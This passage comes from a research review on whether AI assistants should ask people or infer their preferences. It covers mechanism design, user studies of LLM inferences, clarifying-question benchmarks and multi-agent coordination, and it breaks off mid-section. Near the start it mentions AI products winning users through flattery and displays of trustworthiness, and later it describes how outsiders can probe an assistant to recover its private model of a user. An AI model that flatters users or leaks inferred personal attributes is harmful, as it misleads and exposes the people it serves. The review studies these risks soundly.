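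Sellers may also find it cheaper to look trustworthy than to offer proof. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* argues that companies with easily replaceable AI products can attract users through flattery and signs of trustworthiness, and have less reason to supply output that users can verify. Unravelling depends on customers treating missing proof as a bad sign, and a friendly manner may stop them from noticing that it is missing.

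### Honest reports without proof

An auctioneer can't check how much a painting is worth to a bidder, but he can choose rules that give her a reason to report it truthfully. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the painting at 100 can do no better than bid 100. If she bids 90 and a rival bids 95, she loses a painting she could have had for 95. If she bids 110 and a rival bids 105, she pays 105 for something worth 100 to her. A set of rules like this, under which nobody gains by misreporting, is called an incentive-compatible mechanism.

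The bidder can safely reveal her private valuation only if the seller can't exploit it. If he sees her bid of 100 before the auction closes, he can submit a false bid of 99 and take nearly all her gain. So the mechanism needs rules the seller can't change and someone to keep the bids sealed.

That person is a trusted mediator, and mediators are useful outside auctions too. Two friends who want to meet could give their calendars to a scheduling service that returns only an afternoon when both are free. Each friend then learns less about the other than if they had compared calendars directly. But the service has access to both calendars, so the friends have to trust it not to keep or sell them. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that compute a joint result without revealing anyone's inputs, could reduce the need for this trust. It doesn't verify that the inputs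 are true, so a friend could still invent a dental appointment.

Even an honest mediator can't always get people to be honest without losing some worthwhile deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile sale between a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private, if both take part willingly and nobody subsidises the deal. If the buyer's and the seller's valuations are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism lets them trade only when the buyer's is higher by at least a quarter. They then trade in 9/32 of cases, or about 28%, although trade would benefit them both in half of all cases. Most of the lost sales would have brought only small gains, so the mechanism still captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

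### Disclosure with conditions attached

If the parties can prove their private information, a mechanism no longer has to reward them for being honest, but it may still have to protect them from what happens after they disclose it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

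Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and each side would lose 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. A strong country 2 will then accept nothing below 0.6 of the territory, and a weak one nothing below 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is a one in five chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.2. This offer gives country 1 an expected 0.68, against 0.4 from the safe offer of 0.6, but it leads to war whenever country 2 is strong.

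Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weak, and country 1 could use this in a sneak attack. Without inspectors, country 1 has to guess between two possible locations, and the risk of guessing wrong deters it. Suppose that country 1 would gain 0.1 from a successful attack and country 2 would lose 0.3.

| What a strong country 2 does | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
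|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection and goes to war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Admits inspectors without conditions | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Admits inspectors once country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 and not attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Unravelling fails here even though proof is free and always available, because a strong country 2 would rather fight than admit inspectors without conditions. Both sides do better under the agreement in the last row than in the war.

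DiGiovanni and Clifton let each party submit a device that decides both what to disclose and how to act, based on the other party's device. They prove that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off.

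Each program might wait for the other to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that simulate each other and occasionally cooperate unconditionally. A shared random signal makes the simulated copies do so at the same moment. This ends the chain of simulations but makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the chance of unconditional cooperation at each step is 1%, an agent that breaks the agreement can expect to gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

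The practical requirements are more demanding. An agent has to show that the code it has shared controls its behaviour, and a counterpart who reads that code may find the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other agent had withheld. They accept that no current human institution or AI system is both transparent enough and able to make the necessary commitments, and that separately developed agents may not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

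Conditional disclosure doesn't fully restore the freedom to refuse either. The equilibrium holds because the devices impose the harshest punishment they can on any agent that doesn't take part. An agent can insist on how others use its information, but it may face a heavy penalty for keeping that information private.

### What users accept

Researchers can at least ask people which terms they would accept. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that inferred things about them from their chat histories. For example, if a user had asked for help with a sick-leave email, the tool might infer that they felt pressure to work while ill. The tool showed each inference with the messages it was based on.

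After exploring the tool, participants rated about twelve inferences each, 215 in all. They chose half of these themselves, and the tool selected the rest from those it scored as most sensitive. Participants also gave interviews and sketched who should have access to what.

Most participants were more curious than upset. Average comfort was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, although 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences disturbed them most when they were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences of this kind had an average comfort of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. These samples are small, but they support the view that people mind less about what someone learns if they could expect it.

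Accuracy alone didn't make an inference acceptable to participants. They rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these were not worth the system having. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Participants also objected when the tool treated a single request as evidence of a lasting habit, or drew conclusions about them from text they had only pasted in.

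Their comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference and for what.

| User and purpose | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

The tool reached all of these conclusions the same way, so its method can't explain the differences. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had no such bargain with advertisers. They wanted to correct false inferences and to stop some true ones from being shared further. Some wanted inferences to expire when a task ended, and some wanted the platform to ask every time before sharing anything. Monteiro and colleagues warn that constant requests for permission could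 become a burden.

The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and they reacted to inferences that a research tool openly showed them. ChatGPT may infer different things. People who never see what a company has inferred about them can't correct it, and they might react differently if they found out later.

### Agreeing to what one can't foresee

Consent means little if people don't know what they are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short texts that each let a language model infer one personal attribute, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying the attribute. When they learned the answer, nearly half were concerned.

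Wang and colleagues then asked the participants to rewrite the texts to hide the attribute. They succeeded in only 28% of cases, even though they knew what to hide. Their most common strategy, paraphrasing, was the least effective, and vaguer wording worked better. ChatGPT did better than the participants. Someone who agrees to share a paragraph about her weekend is therefore unlikely to know what else it reveals about her.

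A conversation can also draw out more than a person would have volunteered. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users with attributes taken from American census records, each of whom held 80 conversations with an AI assistant. The assistant could consult a memory of earlier conversations in only one of two conditions. They kept the same kind of record in both conditions, then had a model infer the users' attributes from the full record.

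With memory, the assistant gave better answers. Although nobody had designed it to extract anything, its record also revealed more about the user by the later conversations. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, the assistant takes the shifts for granted in a later conversation, and the user confirms this and adds a detail. The simulated users gave away an attribute equally often in their opening messages with or without memory, but in later messages they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without.

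Refusing to answer didn't protect these users. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a version in which users avoided stating their attributes. Users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than those who had it, and after a refusal the model was more likely to guess "not covered". This made its guesses more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. The effect resembles unravelling, except that nobody was proving their insurance status. Correcting a wrong guess didn't protect users either, because the correction revealed the true attribute.

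Kaneko and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was to tell the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The record then revealed about as little as it did without memory, and the answers kept most of their improvement. These results come mainly from tests in which language models played the users. In a pilot with eight people, the record also revealed new attributes more often when memory was on, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect is.

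A user may trust her own assistant with such a record and still lose control of it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can recover parts of an assistant's hidden model of its user by sending ordinary requests and watching its choices. If the assistant suggests vegetarian restaurants to a colleague who never mentioned food preferences, the user may be a vegetarian. If it then orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, that guess is more likely to be right. The colleague can make this inference without asking about the user or seeing the record. Any assistant that acts on what it knows will reveal some of it, so the user's consent would have to cover people she has never dealt with.

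### A ban that consent doesn't lift

The European Union's AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, which took effect on 2 February 2025, applies even if the employee or student consents. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science and the imbalance of power in these settings.

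Unravelling is another argument for leaving out consent. If workers could volunteer for emotion monitoring, cheerful workers might sign up first, and an employer could start to wonder about those who didn't. A ban prevents employers from reading anything into a refusal.

The ban only partly follows the distinction between asking and inferring. An employer may still ask workers how they feel, but on the European Commission's reading, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It doesn't cover software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of her emails, though the emails might reveal just as much and she is no more likely to know that a program is reading them for that purpose. Lawmakers chose a rule that inspectors can apply to particular products much more easily than they could apply a general test of informed consent.

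### Whose consent counts

Consent is difficult to define when both parties are programs. A purchasing agent can accept another agent's terms, but its developer may have trained it to accept any terms. Its acceptance is then weak evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything.

One answer is to rely on the consent of the owner, who authorises her agent to reveal certain facts for certain purposes. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices could let a developer write this permission into code, so that the agent discloses a fact only to a program that is bound to use it in a particular way. The owner still has to foresee what others could infer from those facts, which Wang and colleagues' participants were bad at. And if two agents exchange information about a third person, such as a former employee, the consent of both owners does not protect her.

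Requiring consent for every inference would also make ordinary dealings impossible, since even understanding an answer takes inference. A workable rule would have to govern what the learner keeps, uses or passes on. Monteiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chatbots and propose separate controls for whether a system draws an inference, how long it keeps that inference and who receives it.

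People sometimes welcome silent inferences they never agreed to. A woman fighting back tears in a meeting may be grateful to the colleague who notices and takes over her presentation. Asking her permission to consider her mood would only make things worse. A distressed person may be unable to ask for help, so an assistant that waits for them to raise the subject could fail them when they need it most.

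Monteiro and colleagues' results give this objection some support, since participants were more comfortable with inferences they found useful (correlation 0.61). But an inference can be useful to the person making it without being useful to its subject, and it can still shock the subject even when it is well-intentioned. One participant, on seeing an inference that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." The study didn't test whether she would have welcomed help based on that inference.

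People could agree in advance to certain kinds of inference, for example by letting an assistant watch for signs of a crisis. Asking early matters here as it did with the biased financial adviser, who might agree to be read before she knew the facts and object afterwards. Someone who is well may sensibly agree to such monitoring, then tell the assistant to stop in the middle of a crisis. The designer has to decide beforehand which answer the assistant should obey.

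## Is asking more accurate than inferring?

Psychologists have compared asking with inferring in people, and asking is usually more accurate when the other person knows the answer and has no reason to hide it. Language models benefit less reliably from asking, partly because they often ask poor questions or draw wrong conclusions from the replies.

### Couples who imagined and couples who asked

Many people think they can understand others better by imagining themselves in their place. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of this idea to 336 people for *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), about two-thirds expected imagining another person's perspective to improve accuracy. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no such benefit.

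In the first fifteen experiments, some people named the emotion in a photograph of a stranger's face, posture or eyes. Others watched short videos of strangers and judged whether a smile was genuine or whether someone was lying. In most of the later experiments, people predicted what a romantic partner or a stranger would think of activities, films, jokes or opinions. In each experiment, one group was told to take the other person's perspective and a control group was not.

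Across all the experiments, imagining another person's viewpoint reduced accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect that varied from test to test. It tended to make people rely less on the assumption that others thought as they did, but that assumption is often right, especially between spouses. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had simply assumed they agreed.

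The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, added groups that could ask. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked, and some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

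| What the predictor did | Exact predictions out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.35 and 7.43 | 1.21 and 1.15 | 13.53 and 14.45 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

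Random guessing would get about three predictions right, so after ten years together the couples had learned surprisingly little about each other's opinions on these statements. Asking about half of the statements helped only with that half, because people's opinions on one statement were largely unrelated to their opinions on the others. Every group greatly overestimated its accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 10, predictors who had asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.55 on average, and those who had used any method rated theirs at 7.30, so people who ask may not notice how much asking helps them.

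However, the test favoured asking. Predictions were scored against what the partner wrote down a few minutes after saying much the same thing aloud, and few people would have had a reason to lie about these opinions. The other predictors had no new behaviour to observe and could rely only on memory.

Silent inference can become much more accurate with better evidence. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people guessed, without asking any questions, how someone felt about a series of pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face. But *Through a looking glass darkly*, a 2019 review by Epley and Eyal, suggests that paying more attention to behaviour usually helps only in very specific circumstances, and recommends asking as the most widely effective method.

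### People who could ask but didn't

*Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* (Sabato, Gozlan and Eyal, 2025) reports that later experiments found the same advantage for asking among friends, strangers and ideological opponents. It cites an unpublished manuscript of which Eyal is also an author, so other researchers still need to confirm the result. In the same experiments, predictors who could ask as many questions as they wished asked about only half of the items and were less accurate than predictors who had to ask about everything.

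*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), by a separate Dutch team, found more mixed results. In its first study, 46 people predicted how happy a partner would be with various divisions of money, and could message the partner at any time. Only 12 asked anything relevant. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.77 for those who didn't ask, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the 12 asked a general question or asked about one or two of the thirty divisions, and people can guess fairly well without asking how it feels to get less money than someone else.

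In the team's other two studies, people predicted how expensive a partner would find certain products and what the partner thought about a wide range of topics. Most people asked something, and those who asked predicted better. But only 23% asked thoroughly about the products and 12.5% about the other topics. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

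People who were confident of their predictions were less likely to ask, and telling people that asking was the best strategy didn't change their behaviour. Other research the team reviews suggests that people neglect to ask questions even when the purpose of the exchange is to meet someone else's needs. Doctors in one line of studies interrupted patients after an average of 23 seconds. People choosing a gift tend to think, usually wrongly, that the recipient will appreciate a surprise more than something from a wish list.

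### What behaviour leaves open

Watching an agent for longer can't make up for not asking it what it wants, at least without further assumptions. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that without such assumptions, even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation can't deduce what it wants.

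They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to everything the agent might do or bring about, and a planner p turns those values into actions. The observer sees only the result, p(R), which many different pairs of p and R produce. For example, if a man always takes tea when offered tea or coffee, at least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How he chooses |
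|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | 1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the higher value |
| He is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the lower value |
| He is indifferent | 0 | 0 | He takes tea whatever the values are |

The explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him make more choices can't show which is right. But an assistant that wants to please him should bring tea if he is rational and coffee if he is anti-rational, and needn't bring either if he is indifferent.

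Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward. The rational explanation becomes the anti-rational one if the program reverses the sign of every value and picks the lowest instead of the highest. These changes add only a few lines, however complicated the man's tastes are, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

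The true explanation of someone's behaviour may be more complicated than a false one. Suppose a smoker wants to quit but lights a cigarette after dinner. A true explanation has to include both his wish to stop and the weakness that makes him smoke anyway. A simpler one is that he wants to smoke exactly when he does. More generally, any program that contains a person's real values and failings can also compute his behaviour, and a short addition turns it into one in which he wants whatever he does, or wants nothing. These useless explanations are therefore never much more complicated than the best one, and are probably simpler than the true one, which also has to specify which of his actions were mistakes.

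Observers must therefore make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about how behaviour relates to what is good for the agent. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that people usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when less is at stake. In a standard version, someone who values tea more than coffee by an amount d picks tea with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how reliably he follows his own preferences. If he picks tea nine times in ten, then βd must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Both β and d could be positive, meaning he prefers tea, or both could be negative, meaning he prefers coffee but usually picks tea by mistake. No observation could show that β is positive, so observers have to assume it to conclude that he prefers tea.

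This assumption treats mistakes as random, so it works well for tea but badly for cigarettes. A smoker who smokes after nine dinners in ten looks like someone who is fairly sure he wants to. An observer could also assume that people often give in to cravings, but would then need to decide which actions result from cravings.

Asking helps here because the smoker can say that he wants to stop. The proof covers speech as well, though, since talking is something an agent does. An anti-rational man who preferred coffee might also say that he preferred tea. So someone who asks must still assume that people usually try to say what they want. This seems safer, at least among friends, than assuming that they usually do what they want. It also addresses the smoker's case, in which his words and actions conflict.

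### What people say and what they do

Economists call the preferences people express in answers stated preferences, and those they show in their choices revealed preferences. The two can differ for years. A woman may tell a video service that she likes documentaries and then watch quiz shows every night. Her history is the better basis for predicting what she will watch tonight, but it may be a poor guide for helping her spend her evenings as she would like. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, point out that social media feeds lead people to scroll for longer than they intended, and the time they spend is a sort of revealed preference.

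But her answer may also be wrong. She may have named documentaries because they sound respectable, or because she sincerely imagines herself as someone who enjoys them. Her case resembles the smoker's, and more data about her viewing won't settle it. The service could combine the two methods by showing her that her answer conflicts with her viewing and asking which kind of programme she would like it to suggest.

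Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment on people's limited insight into their own minds. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned position when they explained their choice. An observer could have discovered the effect of position by recording the choices, but not by questioning the shoppers.

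Eyal and colleagues accept that people explain their mental processes badly and misreport on topics where they sense what the questioner wants to hear. But they maintain that what people say about their conscious beliefs and attitudes still predicts behaviour better than anything else. The two reviews they cite for this mainly concern implicit association tests, which infer attitudes from reaction times. Reaction times are a much weaker basis for inference than a year of someone's purchases, so the reviews don't show how well asking compares with using a detailed record of what a person has done.

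Questions also take up the other person's time and patience. The couples had about fifteen seconds for each statement, which is not long to spend on an opinion about a holiday but would be too long at every step of a shopping trip. Some people would also rather not be asked. Sabato and colleagues had 150 adolescents recall a time when they felt upset and wanted a parent to understand how they felt. 43% most wanted the parent to imagine their point of view, and 24% most wanted the parent to ask. Sabato and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted understanding without having to talk about it. Even so, adolescents who thought their parents did ask also tended to feel better understood, though the asking may not have been the cause.

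### Showing instead of telling

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her can choose her actions to make her wishes clear. Assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, model this situation. In these games, a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on.

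In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), a woman values a paperclip at some amount between 0 and 100 cents, and a staple at 100 cents minus that amount. Her robot considers every amount equally likely. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose she values paperclips at 48 cents and staples at 52. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.04, because one of each is worth only $1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she much prefers staples and would make 90 more, worth $46.80. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 4 cents, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth $50.00, which is $3.20 more than the 90 staples.

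In equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents to her. At the lower end, a staple is worth 55.4 cents, so two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × 55.4 cents, or about $51. She gets the same amount from one of each followed by 50 of each. The same tie occurs at the upper end, with paperclips in place of staples.

This mixes the two routes, because the robot learns from behaviour that the woman chose in order to inform it. It would not work if the robot watched in secret. If paperclips were worth 48 cents to her and she didn't know the robot was watching, she would make two staples, and a robot that assumed she was trying to inform it would wrongly conclude that paperclips were worth less than 44.6 cents to her.

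She could also tell the robot that a paperclip is worth 48 cents. Their interests are identical, so it could believe her, and she could then make the two staples she prefers. In this case, telling is better than showing if it costs her less than 4 cents. Showing is more useful when people have preferences, such as how to fold a shirt, that they find hard to put into words.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to assistance games. The robot can interpret the woman's choices only because, under the game's rules, she acts sensibly on her own preferences. If she often made the wrong object through habit or carelessness, the robot would infer the wrong preferences unless it knew this beforehand.

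### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when an assistant should ask instead of guessing. Suppose a user tells her assistant to "book the usual place", and its best guess about which restaurant she means is right with probability p. A correct booking is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth −1, so guessing is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If a question always produces the right answer, but its time and annoyance reduce the value to her by c, asking is worth 1 − c. Asking is better when 1 − c > 2p − 1, or c < 2(1 − p).

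If the guess is right half the time, a question is worthwhile as long as the burden of asking is less than 1, the value of a correct booking. The burden must be below 0.2 if the guess is right 90% of the time, and below 0.02 if it is right 99% of the time. An assistant would annoy her if it asked about everything, but it would sometimes send her to the wrong restaurant if it never asked.

The limit also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If that harm is L instead of 1, the limit becomes (1 − p)(1 + L). Suppose that the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants it to send a resignation letter, and that sending one by mistake would be fifty times as bad as sending a wanted one would be good. It should then ask as long as the inconvenience of the question is less than 0.51, compared with 0.02 for the restaurant at the same level of confidence.

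Answers can also be wrong or misleading. If the assistant acts correctly with probability q after hearing the reply, asking is worthwhile only when c is less than 2(q − p). When q is lower than p, asking does harm even if c is zero, unless the assistant can recognise a bad answer and ignore it.

Results from Eyal and colleagues' couples show how misjudging these probabilities could lead people to ask too little. Predictors who used any method they liked got 24.5% of their predictions exactly right, while those who asked about everything got 43%. If an exact prediction earned one point and any other lost one, asking would add up to 2 × 0.185, or 0.37, points per statement. But the two groups believed they had got 63% and 74% right, which would imply a gain of only 0.22 points. Someone who trusted those beliefs would not ask a question if asking it meant losing 0.3 points, even though it would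 have been worth asking. The exact-match standard is harsh because it treats a near miss as a complete failure, but the predictors used the same standard when they estimated their scores.

### Do language models ask when they should?

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on her credit card, but it pays immediately from her current account, which leaves her overdrawn. One question would have prevented this, but language models tend to answer at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this tendency to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions and gives them little guidance on when to ask one.

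Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions. In the clarifying-question tests, a simulated user makes a request that leaves out something crucial, and another model marks the reply out of ten. A reply that asks about minor details but misses the most important gap loses four points. Across the six behaviours, the models gave people low to moderate support, and more capable models didn't consistently give more.

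A low score for asking isn't always a fault. Sturgeon and colleagues note that an experienced user may know her request is vague and prefer a useful guess that she can correct to a delay. In the calculation, L is small for her because a wrong guess does little harm. The benchmark measures how readily models ask but not how much a wrong guess would harm each user, so it doesn't establish how often they should ask.

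Deng and colleagues measured whether asking questions helped an agent on τ-Bench, a test in which the agent handles customer-service requests for a simulated shop or airline. They added a small language model solely to decide, after each of the agent's actions, whether to ask the customer a question and what to ask. They then trained this model to ask informative questions.

The model earned a reward when the customer's answer to its question raised the probability it gave to a description of the customer's true goal. The reward was the average increase in log probability across the words or word fragments in that description. If the probability of each rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward would be ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The model earned zero for asking nothing. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the customer had revealed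 the goal in reply to vague questions, the model could have earned the reward without learning to ask well.

In one set of tests, the agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without any questions. With the untrained questioner, which asked about four questions per task, success fell slightly to 14.9% and tasks took four more steps on average. After training, the questioner asked only 1.3 questions per task, and success rose to 17.8% with one extra step. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised success by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps. These gains are modest, but they show that asking a few well-chosen questions can help even when asking many poor ones doesn't.

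Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged to be good. The agent then succeeded in 13.2% of tasks, less than with no questions. An agent may learn nothing it needs from questions that a judge considers sensible.

Sikes and Sreedharan compared inferring with asking more directly, using standard planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. Each user had several goals but had told the robot only some of them. The user also had a plan for the robot, based partly on false beliefs about the starting situation. A model received this plan and had to list all the user's goals. In the inferring condition, it listed them immediately. The instructions didn't encourage models to ask questions first, and none did. In the asking condition, the model wrote questions, another model that had been given the goals answered them, and the first model then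 listed the goals.

The table shows the percentage of problems in which two of the models listed every goal and added no false ones.

| Problem | Gemma, inferring | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, inferring | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Serving children's snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Delivering parcels | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Exploring with rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
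| Operating satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking more than tripled Gemma's score on the blocks but made Qwen worse on four of the five problems. With slightly different instructions, asking helped Gemma on all five and Qwen on three. On the rover problem in the table, Qwen's q was 0.37 and its p was 0.52, so it would have done better not to ask even if there were no penalty for asking.

The results were poor partly because the models inferred too much from the answers. Qwen added false goals to about 11% of its lists when it asked no questions, and to about 36% after asking. Gemma's figure rose from 17% to 33%. The answers were also unreliable. The model playing the user sometimes repeated the question or wrongly claimed that the robot already had a complete list of goals. At other times it recited all the goals, which left the questioner with nothing to work out.

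The asking condition still relied on inference, because the models had access to the user's plan when they wrote their questions. In a rover problem, for example, the plan included calibrating the camera for a certain object, which the stated goals didn't explain, so one model asked whether the user wanted a picture of that object.

Sikes and Sreedharan used open models of modest size, so stronger ones may make better use of the answers. A real user would probably be less likely than the simulated one to repeat the question, but she might not be able to list all her goals when asked.

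## What helps AI agents coordinate when they share a goal?

Agents that share a goal already know what the others want, but they still need to know what the others are about to do. Two robots clearing a table may both reach for the same plate, or each may leave the last glass to the other. They can avoid this by watching each other, predicting each other's next move, or announcing what they intend to do. Researchers have recently tried all three methods with language models, though in different tasks.

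### Seeing, sharing and predicting in a simulated house

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had two agents do chores together in a simulated house. One agent was a robot and the other played a human, and the same language model chose both agents' actions. A typical task was to move plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Both agents knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects. Both could carry things, but only the simulated human could clean, fill, pour or switch things on.

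The experiment varied three kinds of help. In some runs, agents in the same room could see each other's actions, such as picking up an apple, and the objects in each other's view. In some runs, the system merged what the two agents knew about the location and state of objects whenever they shared a room. It didn't label the source, so an agent couldn't tell whether it had noticed a change itself or learned it from its partner. In some runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

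Szlatincsán and colleagues tested all eight combinations with four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2) on the same 1,000 tasks. The table shows DeepSeek's results.

| What the agents had | Success without prediction | Success with prediction | Steps without prediction | Steps with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sight nor shared knowledge | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 5,486 |
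| Shared knowledge of objects | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 4,249 |
| Sight of the partner | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 3,927 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 3,551 |

Sharing knowledge of objects cut the number of steps by 23% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini, with almost no change in success. Seeing the partner reduced wasted work for all four models. For DeepSeek, unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38% of actions to 28%. Much of the time saved came at the end of tasks, when the robot had usually finished and the simulated human was still working alone.

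The success rate of the smallest model, Llama 8B, fell from 60.9% to 54.3% with shared knowledge alone, but rose to 62.3% when the model could also see its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't interpret unexplained changes, such as a cup that was suddenly on a different table, but they didn't test this. If they are right, it would help to label the source of shared information, as an ordinary message does automatically.

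Having to predict the partner's next action lowered success in fifteen of sixteen comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. The exception was Llama 8B with shared knowledge alone. Each combination ran only once, so chance could explain a small difference in any one comparison, but it is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

The predictions were poor. Even the best predictor, the larger Llama model, named the right type of next action, such as walking or picking something up, only about 35% of the time. In a further test, the two Llama models had every object's location and were still wrong more than half the time. An agent that wrongly predicts that its partner will fetch the last plate may leave it on the table. Such mistakes could explain why success fell even though agents did less unnecessary work in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

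Predicting reduced DeepSeek's success less when its agents had better evidence. As they saw and shared more, its robot's accuracy rose from 28% to 49% on an easier measure that also counted the partner's current action as correct. Over the same range, the loss of success from predicting fell from 7.1 points to 2.4. The Llama models showed no such link, but a model that predicted much better than any of these four might benefit from predicting. The instruction to predict also came with a longer prompt, which may have caused some of the loss.

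The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against making weak predictors act on their guesses than against silent inference in general. Being able to see the partner helped, and an agent that fetches a second plate because it sees its partner carrying one is also inferring something from behaviour.

The experiment doesn't test open communication either, because the agents shared information about objects but never exchanged intentions or plans. There are two hints that exchanging them would have helped. When the Llama models knew where everything was, 86% and 94% of their wasted effort remained, because an agent that knows where the plates are still doesn't know who will carry them. Szlatincsán and colleagues also cite earlier work with these chores in which agents became more efficient when a central controller gave them access to each other's intentions. But agents under one controller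 don't have to work out what to tell each other or whether to believe it.

### Taking the messages away

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could say anything to each other. Three agents explored a dangerous world, gathered materials, made tools and fought monsters. Some jobs required two or three of them to act on the same target in the same step. Others required one agent to start and another to finish within a short time.

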